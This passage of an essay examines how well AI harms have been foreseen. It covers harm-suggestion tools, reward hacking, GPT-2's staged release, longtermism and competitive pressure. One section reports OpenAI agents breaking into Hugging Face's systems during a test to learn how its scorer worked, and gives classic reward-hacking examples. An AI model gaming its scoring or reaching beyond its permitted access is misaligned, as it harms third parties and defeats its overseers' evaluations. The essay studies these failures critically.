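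In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back at least once to the researchers behind every large proposal and 29% of the smaller ones. In a survey afterwards, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and every respondent was willing to go through it again. Stanford University's *Ethics Society Review* gives 95% confidence intervals of 37% to 77% for the first figure and 87% to 100% for the second, which is consistent with a small sample of about 26 people. By late 2024 the process had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million of research, according to Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024).

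The review avoids the main weakness of the NeurIPS statements because it happens before researchers have made their decisions. But a panel can change a project's design by raising the wrong concern, so its influence does not show that it foresaw harms accurately. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, unrepresentative data and dual use, meaning harmful uses of work intended to do good. All of these problems have many precedents. The results suggest that a panel can get researchers to deal with familiar problems early, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find new ones.

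### Tools that suggest harms

Other researchers have built software that suggests harms to developers while they work. One such tool, which *Farsight* (2024) introduces, is for people who build applications by writing instructions, or prompts, for a language model. It works in four steps:

1. The developer writes a prompt, such as the instructions for a therapy chatbot, in an ordinary programming tool.
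2. The software turns the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this list with those of past incident reports, and shows the reports that are closest.
3. A language model proposes ways people might use the application, who would be affected and how they might come to harm.
4. The developer explores these suggestions and edits them.

The designers tested Farsight with 42 people who build AI prototypes. After using it, participants were better at identifying possible harms without its help, which suggests that they had learned something and had not merely copied the tool's suggestions. They also thought more about end users and people affected indirectly, and less about the model itself. But the study did not follow the applications into use to see which harms occurred.

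In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) try to connect each harm to its cause. They start from five kinds of bias that can enter a system as people collect data, design the model, evaluate it and deploy it. For a given field, such as hiring, they write short fictional scenarios in which one of these biases affects a particular group. A hiring scenario might describe software tested only on applicants from large cities that then ranks people from small towns. Human participants and a language model then judge which types of harm could follow, and the researchers arrange the answers in a table with affected groups as rows and biases as columns.

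Developers can use the table, unlike a plain list of harms, to see where to intervene. If participants connect lost job opportunities mainly with poor testing, the developer knows to improve the tests. Tantalaki and colleagues applied the method to hiring and medical diagnosis, and found that participants linked the same bias to different harms in the two settings. They describe these links as perceived. Participants' opinions can show that a harm is plausible, but not how often the bias causes it.

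Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, ask which past failures are relevant to a new product. Their system draws on 2,034 recorded incidents and compares a product with each of them on eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The relevance score is

score = σ(Σ *β*ᵢ*m*ᵢ + *β*ₜ*s* + *b*),

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident match on feature *i* and 0 if they don't, *s* is the similarity of their descriptions, the weights *β* and the constant *b* come from training, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The type of technology has the largest weight, 1.178. If an incident would otherwise score 0.50, a match on technology raises it to 0.76, while a match on the way users interact with the product, with a weight of 0.489, raises it to only 0.62.

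For a digital wallet, this method selected an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. A simpler method that compared only the descriptions selected a dispute about the images used to train an art generator. The privacy breach is more useful to a company whose wallet will store customers' receipts, although it comes from a different industry.

To test the system more widely, Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 products not used in training. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated the new method's choice as better in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2%. But GPT-4o had also described the features and produced the relevance ratings from which the system learned, so the result partly reflects agreement with its own earlier output. One of the researchers also judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified the judgements, which matched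 GPT-4o's in 86% of cases. This makes the result more credible, though both researchers had helped to build the system.

Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people, most with some years of experience in AI, to plan a risk assessment before and after using RiskLens. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, as the researchers point out, and anyone who spends an hour or more revising a plan is likely to think it has improved.

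### Whether a longer list is a better one

A list of possible harms can fail by leaving out harms that occur or by including many that don't. Researchers who study search engines measure these two kinds of failure separately, as recall and precision. For a list of harms, recall is the share of actual harms that the list included, and precision is the share of listed harms that occurred.

Suppose a product eventually causes eight kinds of harm. A team that listed ten possible harms, including four of the eight, has a recall of 50% and a precision of 40%. With a tool's help, the team lists 40 possible harms, including six of the eight. Recall rises to 75%, but precision falls to 15%, and the team has to deal with 30 more suspicions to catch two more harms. If dealing with a suspicion takes one unit of work and repairing a real harm later takes 30, the longer list is worthwhile because it saves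 60 units of work for 30 units of extra work. If a late repair takes only ten units, the longer list saves 20 units for the same 30 and isn't worthwhile.

The evaluations of Farsight, ECHO and RiskLens measured neither quantity. Precision is hard to measure because a team that acts on a good warning may prevent the harm that would have confirmed it. RiskLens comes closest to a test against later events. Tang and colleagues trained it on records up to October 2024 and applied it to 150 products that appeared afterwards, where GPT-4o preferred the incidents it chose 85.3% of the time. The test shows that the method kept working as products changed, with the share that act autonomously rising from 1% to 18% between the two periods. However, it doesn't show whether any of those products later failed in the way the chosen incident suggested.

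The evidence on recall is better. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and found about 575,000 that seemed to concern harm from AI. They built a classification from the posts alone, then compared it with lists that experts had drawn up in advance.

The experts' lists identified the broad categories of harm well, as users' complaints covered the established risks. But their posts described more specific harms that the lists had missed, including distinct kinds of privacy violation. Over the 18 months, Rowe and colleagues also observed growing concern about employers adopting AI too early, AI agents breaching privacy and security, and people grieving AI companions that had been discontinued.

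These posts are noisy evidence. In a sample the researchers checked, about three in ten of the posts the model had selected did not describe harm from AI. The data include fears as well as experiences, and Reddit's users are younger, more male and more American than the public. Even so, the pattern fits what Nanayakkara and colleagues found in the impact statements. Researchers are fairly good at naming general kinds of harm and much weaker on the details. Developers need the details, because listing "privacy" or "wellbeing" as a risk would not have prompted anyone at a companion company to plan how to close the service without distressing its users.

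### Reward hacking, from 2016 to 2026

Warnings published years ago test researchers' foresight more directly than lists of harms do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016, contains one of the best-known warnings. It describes reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess could collect the reward by closing its eyes.

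Amodei and colleagues mentioned an earlier experiment in which engineers used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that would keep time, and got a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. They added the prediction that such failures would become more common and more serious as systems grew more capable. Later in 2016, OpenAI reported that a program playing a boat-racing game had learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned more points than finishing the race.

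In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and judged in August that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

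If METR is right, the incident supports the central idea of the 2016 warning, because the agents put their effort into the scoring rather than the task. The match is imperfect, since learning how a scorer works is different from cheating it, though it could be a step towards cheating. METR also had to infer the purpose of the attack partly from what the agents wrote, and OpenAI's Pachocki has warned that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it does.

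The warning was also general. Amodei and colleagues predicted a type of failure, but not that it would involve many agents working together or harm a company with no part in the test. Someone who read the paper in 2016 would have had good reason to check whether systems were gaming their scores, but no particular reason to warn Hugging Face. The warning was still a considerable success for foresight, because the general idea was enough to justify years of research on better ways to score systems and contain them during tests.

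### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's 2019 warning about its language model GPT-2 is the usual example of one that did not come true. When it announced the model that February, the company said people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam, so it first released only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

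One possible explanation, and the one supporters of a cautious release would prefer, is that the danger was real and the delay gave others time to prepare. But in August 2019, two computer scientists who had studied at Brown University released their own model, the same size as the full GPT-2. This counts against the explanation, because people who wanted to misuse such a model could have had one three months before OpenAI's release, and misuse was still hard to find.

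Another explanation is that the misuse happened where OpenAI could not see it. The company could watch public forums but not private ones, and it is difficult to prove that a computer wrote a given piece of spam. Undetected misuse remains possible, but that possibility is not evidence that the warning was right.

The simplest explanation is that GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth misusing. People who wanted to deceive others could already write their own lies, and GPT-2's text often wandered off the subject. If so, OpenAI correctly identified a kind of misuse but expected it from too early a model. In one incident in the RiskLens records, researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. This was a demonstration, not a crime, but it shows that later models could be misused in the way OpenAI had feared GPT-2 would be.

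It would be too generous to count this as a success, because the warning was about a developer's decision to release a particular model in 2019. If harm from any later system could confirm a warning, the warning could never be wrong. But the failed prediction doesn't show that delaying the release was a bad decision. OpenAI did not claim that misuse was certain, and a 10% chance of harm means that nothing happens nine times out of ten. The delay lasted nine months and deprived people of a model that few of them needed. A precaution with such small drawbacks can be reasonable even if it usually turns out to be unnecessary.

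### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent forecasts have underestimated what AI can do, although the case of GPT-2 might suggest that experts exaggerate it. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and successful amateur forecasters for probabilities and compares them with what happens. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

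These errors are compatible, because OpenAI overestimated how much harm people would do with a given model, while the institute's experts underestimated how soon better models would arrive. The institute's finding is about benchmark results, which don't directly measure harm and which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a poor guide to practical use.

Errors in predicting when a capability will arrive matter for the timing of precautions. Suppose experts expect a dangerous capability in three years, and a developer plans to have its safeguards ready by then. If the capability arrives in 18 months, the developer will be unprotected for a year and a half, even though it correctly identified the danger and the remedy. To avoid this, a developer has to tie its safeguards to what a system can do rather than to a date, and test for the capability often enough to notice when it arrives.

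### Missing a harm, neglecting it and imagining it

People often describe all three of these as failures of foresight, but they have different causes and remedies.

Sometimes nobody foresees a harm. OpenAI's existing tests did not capture certain failures in its long-running model, and apparently nobody foresaw some of the distress that Rowe and colleagues found among users of AI companions. More careful analysis might have helped, but some harms will always go unforeseen. The best remedies are to involve people with different experience, release a system in steps where that is safe, and watch for complaints. Most of these are reactive or combine reaction with anticipation.

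In other cases people foresee the harm but do too little about it. The engineers who warned about the *Challenger* shuttle's seals understood the danger, but their managers launched anyway. Reward hacking partly fits this description. An OpenAI researcher co-wrote the 2016 paper, and the company published its own example within months, so it had known of the problem for ten years when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its precautions were not enough. The company needed stronger containment, or someone with the authority to stop the test until it was in place. More foresight would not have solved this problem.

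Neglect can be hard to distinguish from ignorance after a harm occurs, because the difference depends on what people knew and when. A company that follows the legal advice Casper and colleagues quote, and keeps no record of the dangers it notices, can later claim that nobody foresaw the harm. Some harms that seem unforeseeable may therefore have been foreseen but not recorded.

Finally, people may foresee a harm that does not occur. The misuse feared from GPT-2 is an example, and the chain reaction in the atmosphere that some physicists feared before the first atomic test may be another. These errors waste money and delay useful products, and they may make people less willing to listen to later warnings. It helps to estimate how likely each harm is, and to prefer precautions that are cheap or easy to reverse when nobody can make a good estimate. Involving more people in an assessment does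 not help, since it usually adds to the list of possible harms.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. After an unforeseen harm, a company may tell its staff to report every conceivable danger, and then lack the time to act on the serious ones.

### Hindsight and selective counting

The cases of reward hacking and GPT-2 are famous because of how they turned out, so they are a poor basis for judging how often researchers are right.

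Hindsight is one reason it is hard to judge how well researchers have foreseen harms. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told an ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Similarly, a reader who knows about the break-in at Hugging Face may think the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted it, although the paper describes a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes.

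Starting with an incident and looking back for a warning is also a biased way to measure foresight. Researchers have published so many warnings that such a search will usually find one. It would be fairer to start with all the warnings from a given year, including forgotten ones, and count how many came true. Incident databases can't correct this bias on their own, because they record harms that occurred and omit predicted harms that did not.

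Forecasters deal with this problem by attaching a probability and a date to each prediction and scoring all of them. A common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two researchers assess the same 20 possible harms, and one occurs. The more worried researcher gave each harm a 50% chance, for an average score of 0.25. The calmer one gave each a 5% chance, for an average of 0.0475. The worried researcher did about five times worse, but a newspaper that reported only the harm that occurred would say that the worried researcher saw it coming and the calmer one dismissed it.

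The same method would also penalize a researcher for being too calm. If ten of the 20 harms had occurred, the worried researcher would still score 0.25, while the calm one would score about 0.45. Nobody can say which of them the field of AI safety more closely resembles, because few of its warnings have included a probability or a date. The warnings from Amodei and colleagues in 2016 and from OpenAI when it held back GPT-2 included neither.

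## Responsibility to future generations

A developer has a reason to act on a warning only if it owes something to the people who would suffer. Many advocates of precaution extend this duty to people who do not exist yet. They understand the duty in different ways, so an objection that defeats one version may not defeat another.

### Hans Jonas and the duties that come with power

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that technology had made earlier ethics inadequate. *La última frontera de la filosofía* (Moreta Reyes, 2025) summarises the three assumptions that Jonas found in earlier ethics: the human condition is fixed, people's actions do not reach far in space or time, and nature can withstand whatever people do to it. Nuclear weapons and environmental damage had undermined all three. People could now ruin the lives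 of others thousands of years in the future, who cannot protest.

Most duties have a matching claim, as when a borrower owes money because a lender can demand it back. Jonas thought that power over someone helpless creates a duty without any such claim, and his model was a parent's care for a newborn. He concluded that people must act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works*, 2004). Genuine human life means more than survival, so a future in which machines kept people comfortable but made every decision for them would probably fail Jonas's test.

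Jonas also held that forecasts of harm deserve more weight than forecasts of benefit. He reasoned that people may gamble with what is theirs, but may not risk the whole of humanity in the hope of improvement. He called his method the heuristics of fear because people often notice the value of something only when they imagine losing it. In *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, Ferguson (2025) argues that when Jonas says citizens "ought" to fear for future generations, he means more than that such fear would be fitting, useful or virtuous.

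The rule works best when only one of the options could end in disaster. If building a powerful AI system and holding it back could both end in disaster, the rule does not determine which bad forecast should take priority. Sunstein makes the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle.

In a passage that appears in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology philosophy and faith*, Jonas wrote that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", so it is unjust to mock the alarmists when things turn out well. He is right about warnings that people heeded, but his defence would also excuse someone who warned of a danger that never existed. Lazar's account of discriminatory algorithms has the same weakness.

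### Counting the lives that extinction would prevent

Consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their results are, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second kills only slightly more people, but Parfit thought it many times worse because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed.

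In 2013, Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction could prevent. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and attributed more of it to AI than to any other source.

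The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the most systematic version of this argument. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 draft that they developed further in a 2021 paper of the same title, defends the stronger claim that in many decisions the best options are those with the best effects on the very long run. Recorded history is 5,000 years long, but humanity would have more than 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species, so the expected number of future people is huge. The stronger claim follows if consequences matter equally whenever they occur and people can influence the far future at all.

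Much of the argument depends on the condition about influence, because most effects of an action fade. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in states that tend to persist once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. For anyone who doubts that good projects exist today, they suggest funding research to find some.

So far this is only a claim about which options are best. To show that people are obliged to choose them, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that when the stakes are high enough, the ordinary freedom to favour one's own projects and limits on what one may do to others matter little by comparison.

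### Holding the world in trust

A trustee looks after property for others and does not decide how they will use it. In 1989 the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss applied this idea to the environment, arguing that each generation should leave the next a range of options as wide as its own. Ord takes a related view of humanity's potential. He wants the present generation to make the world safe and leave its successors time to work out what to do with that potential. He also argues that people alive today inherited the work of earlier generations and would be throwing it away if they failed to keep the world safe.

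A trustee also has to consider lasting harms that could occur without anyone dying. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) includes the possibility that AI helps to "lock in" some feature of the world for an extremely long time, for example by making a totalitarian regime robust. A hiring model that copies ten years of managers' decisions locks in their patterns on a very small scale, but a company can retrain it.

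A trustee who keeps options open for future generations does not need to know what values they will hold, because the point is to let them choose. This view therefore has an answer to Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics, that nobody knows this. However, every generation closes some options, and some are worth closing, as when doctors eradicated smallpox. A trustee must still judge which options are worth keeping, and so cannot avoid questions of value altogether.

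### The non-identity problem

Parfit raised a difficulty for the idea that we can harm future people. Moreta Reyes illustrates it with two energy policies, one of which leads to a climate disaster in 200 years. The choice of policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries entirely different people would exist under each policy. Those who live through the disaster cannot say that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

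A widely used hiring model would have the same effect, since it changes who works together and therefore who starts a family together. A person born in 2060 to parents who met at work might grow up in a society that the model has made less fair, but could hardly claim that they would have been better off without it, because their parents might never have met.

The problem is serious for those who think that developers owe future individuals a duty not to harm them, which is the natural reading of the premise about duties. It is less serious for the idea of trusteeship, because people can set up a trust for grandchildren without knowing who they will be. Jonas largely avoids the problem because he held that the basic duty is owed to the idea of humanity and requires that human beings exist, whichever ones they are.

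Consequentialists avoid the non-identity problem by comparing whole outcomes, and hold that a world with a climate disaster is worse than one without it, even if no individual is worse off. But to count 10¹⁶ future lives as lost, they must also say that adding happy people makes a world better. The philosopher Jan Narveson denied this in 1973, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists his view among the possible grounds for denying that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe.

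Greaves and MacAskill avoid Narveson's objection by arguing that people can also improve the lives of a large future population without making it larger (Southan 2022, *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*). But most actions that improve those lives also change who lives them, which raises the non-identity problem again. Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that this weakens the step from what is best to what people must do. Breaking a serious promise may be right if doing so saves a million people from misery, but it is less obvious that someone should break it so that a million happy people are born instead of a million different, less happy ones.

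### The case from people now alive

The case for protecting people alive today does not depend on duties to future generations. About 8 billion people are alive, so a precaution that cuts the risk of AI killing everyone within their lifetimes by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. Including Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives raises the figure to about 10¹⁴, more than a million times larger.

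In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism, because governments' ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports it. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million a life, the benefits of a $100 billion programme match its cost if it saves 10,000 Americans in expectation. The programme would need to reduce the average risk of death among about 340 million Americans by only about 0.003 percentage points.

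Spending can pass that test without being the best use of money. Suppose it would cost $1 trillion to cut the risk by one percentage point. Counting only people now alive, that is $12,500 for each expected life saved, which is cheap for a government. But the most effective health charities can save a life for about $5,000, so a donor would do more good by giving to them. Counting 10¹⁴ lives, the cost falls to $1 per life, which no charity could match.

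Precaution may therefore be justified even if we count only people alive today, but its rank against other causes may depend on counting future generations. Nobody knows how much it would cost to reduce the risk by one percentage point. If it cost $100 billion, precaution would be more cost-effective than the health charities even without counting future people.

The case from present people is also incomplete, because it gives little reason to worry about an extinction in 2150 or a lasting tyranny that begins after everyone now alive has died. It also depends on precautions actually reducing risk. Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading arguments do not show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other things. If he is right that AI systems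 could be similar, a precaution against power-seeking prevents fewer deaths than its supporters think, and problems such as poverty and climate change become relatively more important.

### Thorstad's argument from repeated danger

Longtermists usually say that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it is therefore enormously valuable. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts their values for the sake of argument and replies that these two claims conflict. If every century is dangerous, humanity will probably not last long even if it survives this one, so preventing extinction now is worth less.

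Suppose each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the next *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, and the expected value of the future is

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, the expected value is 4*v*, or four expected centuries. If people remove this century's risk entirely, the first term becomes 1, the others become 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and the total rises to 5*v*. Even complete success therefore gains only one century's value. Halving this century's risk gains half a century's value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a tenth as much when the risk starts at 20% as when it starts at 2%.

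Thorstad tries several changes that favour longtermists. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v*, up from 0.1*v*. If people could cut the risk by a tenth in every century at once, the gain would still be only five ninths of *v*.

The reply fails if risk later falls permanently. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about 999 more, or 1,000 in total. The chance of surviving this century is 80%, so the expected value is 800*v*. Removing this century's risk raises it to 1,000*v*, a gain of 200 centuries instead of one.

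This belief that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period is the "time of perils" hypothesis, a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad calculates how much a 10% cut in this century's risk (from 20% to 18%) is worth for different lengths of the dangerous period:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
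|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving it, so even a very safe future afterward adds almost nothing.

### Whether the danger will pass

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this hope too vague, and too weak where he can make it precise. For example, if a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone, it would take at most twenty times as many people into account, but the hypothesis requires risk to fall by a much larger factor.

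Another argument, from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that as people grow richer, they value additional consumption less and survival more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear AI think the danger comes from technology. Some safety technology is also dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

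AI itself might end the dangerous period, for instance if one capable system managed all the other risks. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside as too large for his paper, so his argument is incomplete on the point that matters most for AI. A trustee would also worry about this outcome, because it might deprive later generations of any say.

Thorstad's doubts do not make constant risk the safer assumption. Humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible at a risk of 20% a century. Anyone who accepts that figure for today therefore already thinks the risk has changed, and it could change again in either direction.

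Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives also assumes that humanity lasts another 10 million centuries. Even a 1% chance of lasting that long would require an average risk below about one in two million per century. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* reports Thorstad's objection that such calculations assume a reduction in the total risk over the whole future, when people can usually affect only the risk in their own century.

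The following estimates use Bostrom's billion lives for each later century, and the same invented price of $1 trillion for cutting this century's risk by one percentage point:

| After this century | Expected later lives, if people survive it | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later lives do not count | – | 80 million | $12,500 |
| Risk stays at 20% a century | 4 billion | 120 million | $8,300 |
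| Risk falls to 0.1% a century | 999 billion | 10 billion | $100 |
| Humanity lasts a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 1 cent |

If the risk stays high, counting future people makes the precaution only 50% more valuable than counting present people alone, and a health charity that saves a life for $5,000 still does more good per dollar. If the risk falls to 0.1%, the precaution does far more good per dollar than the charity, even without assuming that humanity will last a billion years.

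### Cluelessness about distant effects

A driver who stops to let someone cross the road delays the cars behind her, and so may change which children their drivers later conceive. Over the centuries, those children and their descendants will do far more good and harm than she did by stopping. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that such unknown effects leave people with no idea which actions have the best consequences.

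A driver can say that the unknown effects of her driving are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. A government deciding whether to slow AI research cannot say this so easily, because it has particular reasons to expect both good and bad distant effects. A delay might give safety researchers more time, but it might also let a less careful developer take the lead, and nobody knows how to weigh these effects against each other over a thousand years.

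Longtermists answer that extinction is an exception, since people can predict at least one lasting effect of preventing it, namely that later generations will exist. They add that a sceptic must be almost certain that billions spent by capable people would not reduce the risk by even a tiny fraction. Moreta Reyes recommends strategies, such as greater international cooperation, that look good under many assumptions.

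These answers show that people can affect whether there is a future, but not that the future will be good. Later generations might suffer terribly, or machines that replace humanity might live better lives than people do. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, finds that under a strong form of ignorance about the future's value, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. Someone who accepts this can still object to the deaths of 8 billion people. Doubt about the future's value therefore lowers the priority of precaution relative to other causes more than it weakens the case for taking precautions at all.

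### Democratic legitimacy

In the longtermist calculation, possible future people vastly outnumber living voters, so a government that gave each of them equal weight would have to accept extreme sacrifices by its citizens for a minuscule reduction in existential risk. Shulman and Thornley say that the argument "overshoots", and conclude that democratic governments cannot use it to guide catastrophe policy. They would have governments fund the measures that pass a cost-benefit test, and also spend whatever citizens are willing to give for the sake of future generations.

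Jonas wrote about whether tyranny might be necessary to stop an ecological crisis, and critics have called him an authoritarian for it. His defenders read these passages as another use of fear, meant to make people change voluntarily while they still can.

A defender of future generations can answer that the living are not neutral about what they owe to people who cannot vote. Democracies already protect some non-voters, such as children, even when a majority objects. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, argue that the standard case for longtermism is stronger for institutions than for individual action. Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, but Thorstad doubts that voters would tolerate a system much more patient than they are.

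These answers support reforms that citizens can debate and reverse. They give much less support to a private company that claims to act for future generations, because nobody has authorised it to do so. This objection applies to a developer that justifies building a dangerous system by the future benefits it promises, and also to one that decides alone which technologies to withhold from the rest of the world.

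### Gebru and Torres's objection

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attack the motives and effects of this way of thinking in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they inspire the race to build artificial general intelligence. On their account, followers use a vision of a perfect future to excuse harm to people today, such as the exploitation of poorly paid data labelers. Their criticism goes beyond the charge that talk of extinction distracts people, because they think the same ideology helps create the danger.

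An idea's origins do not show that it is false, and many longtermists reject eugenics. Torres has made a stronger argument elsewhere, using a choice between two buttons. One saves a billion living people from electrocution, and the other very slightly reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the second button is better if it reduces that chance by more than one in ten million.

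Longtermists can reply that morality limits what people may do for the sake of good results, but this reply is much weaker for those who rely on Greaves and MacAskill's argument about high stakes, which is meant to show that such limits matter less as the stakes rise. The more secure response is to refuse to let tiny changes in probability decide such cases, although it is hard to say which changes count as tiny.

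The objection does not affect the case for anticipating harm to people now alive. Gebru and Torres also do not oppose anticipating harm. They want engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks because engineers can test such systems for safety, whereas nobody can specify what to test for in a machine meant to do everything.

### Founding texts and recent ones

Several of the texts that shaped this debate emphasise future generations. Jonas makes them central, and Bostrom defined existential disasters in 2002 partly by their effects on civilisation "for all time to come". But the arguments in Wiener's 1960 warning and the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues don't depend on future generations. Wiener writes mainly about people losing control of machines they are using, and the 2016 paper covers accidents such as a cleaning robot that exploits a flaw in its reward function.

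Recent writing is also divided between concern for future generations and concern for people alive now. Moreta Reyes appeals to future generations throughout, and *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) contains more than 600 pages by supporters and critics of longtermism. Katzman and colleagues wrote about veterans who need counselling, Casper and colleagues about what the public is entitled to know, and Rowe and colleagues about users' existing complaints. Shulman and Thornley base policy on the interests and wishes of living citizens, even though their chapter appears in *Essays on Longtermism*.

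| | Future generations central | Argument works for people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Founding texts | Jonas (1979), Bostrom (2002) | Wiener (1960), Amodei and colleagues (2016) |
| Texts from 2025 and 2026 | Moreta Reyes | Katzman and colleagues, Casper and colleagues, Rowe and colleagues, Shulman and Thornley |

In the later period, the count leans towards people now alive, but it doesn't establish a trend because it covers only nine works from different fields. Adding two or three longtermist papers from 2025 would even out the second row. Thorstad (2026), in contrast, writes that longtermists increasingly stress risks that could prevent future generations from being born, though he gives no count.

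There are reasons to expect a real shift from appeals about future generations to appeals about people alive today. Someone who thinks dangerous systems are a few years away doesn't need to mention future generations, because the victims would include the reader. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people worry more about threats to jobs and relationships than about extinction, which gives campaigners another reason to talk about the present. To find out whether the shift has happened, researchers would have to count the appeals to each group year by year in a fixed body of writing, such as every paper on AI risk at one conference.

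## Why competition is expected to reduce precaution

A developer may accept that it has a duty to others to take precautions and still cut them to keep a rival from overtaking it. This premise rests mainly on economic reasoning and mathematical models, since direct evidence is scarce.

### Why customers, courts and regulators may not be enough

In most industries, companies have reasons to make safe products even if they care only about profit. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) trace these reasons to customers, liability law and regulation, all of which, they argue, appear to be weaker in AI than elsewhere. They were all affiliated with OpenAI at the time, so they were describing pressures on their own organisation.

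Customers reward safety only if they can recognise it. An employer can easily see how quickly a hiring model ranks applicants, but not whether it treats them fairly. Customers can learn from reports of failures, but only after someone has suffered them. The developer may not know how safe its product is either, because neural networks are hard to interpret. A developer that overestimates its product's safety will spend too little on testing.

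Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay for the protection of others. When a court buys software that estimates whether an accused person will reoffend, a biased estimate harms the accused and not the court. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality.

Liability law can make a company pay for such harm, but only if the victims can trace it to that company, which would be hard for a gradual loss of trust in online information. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would be worth $10 billion to society.

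Regulators could require precautions, but they would have to understand the technology well enough to choose the right ones. Askell and colleagues warn that bad rules can discourage innovation and even increase risk. They add that AI companies can move to another country fairly easily, which tempts governments to compete by offering looser rules. They also say that regulators may be too slow for systems that act much faster than people do.

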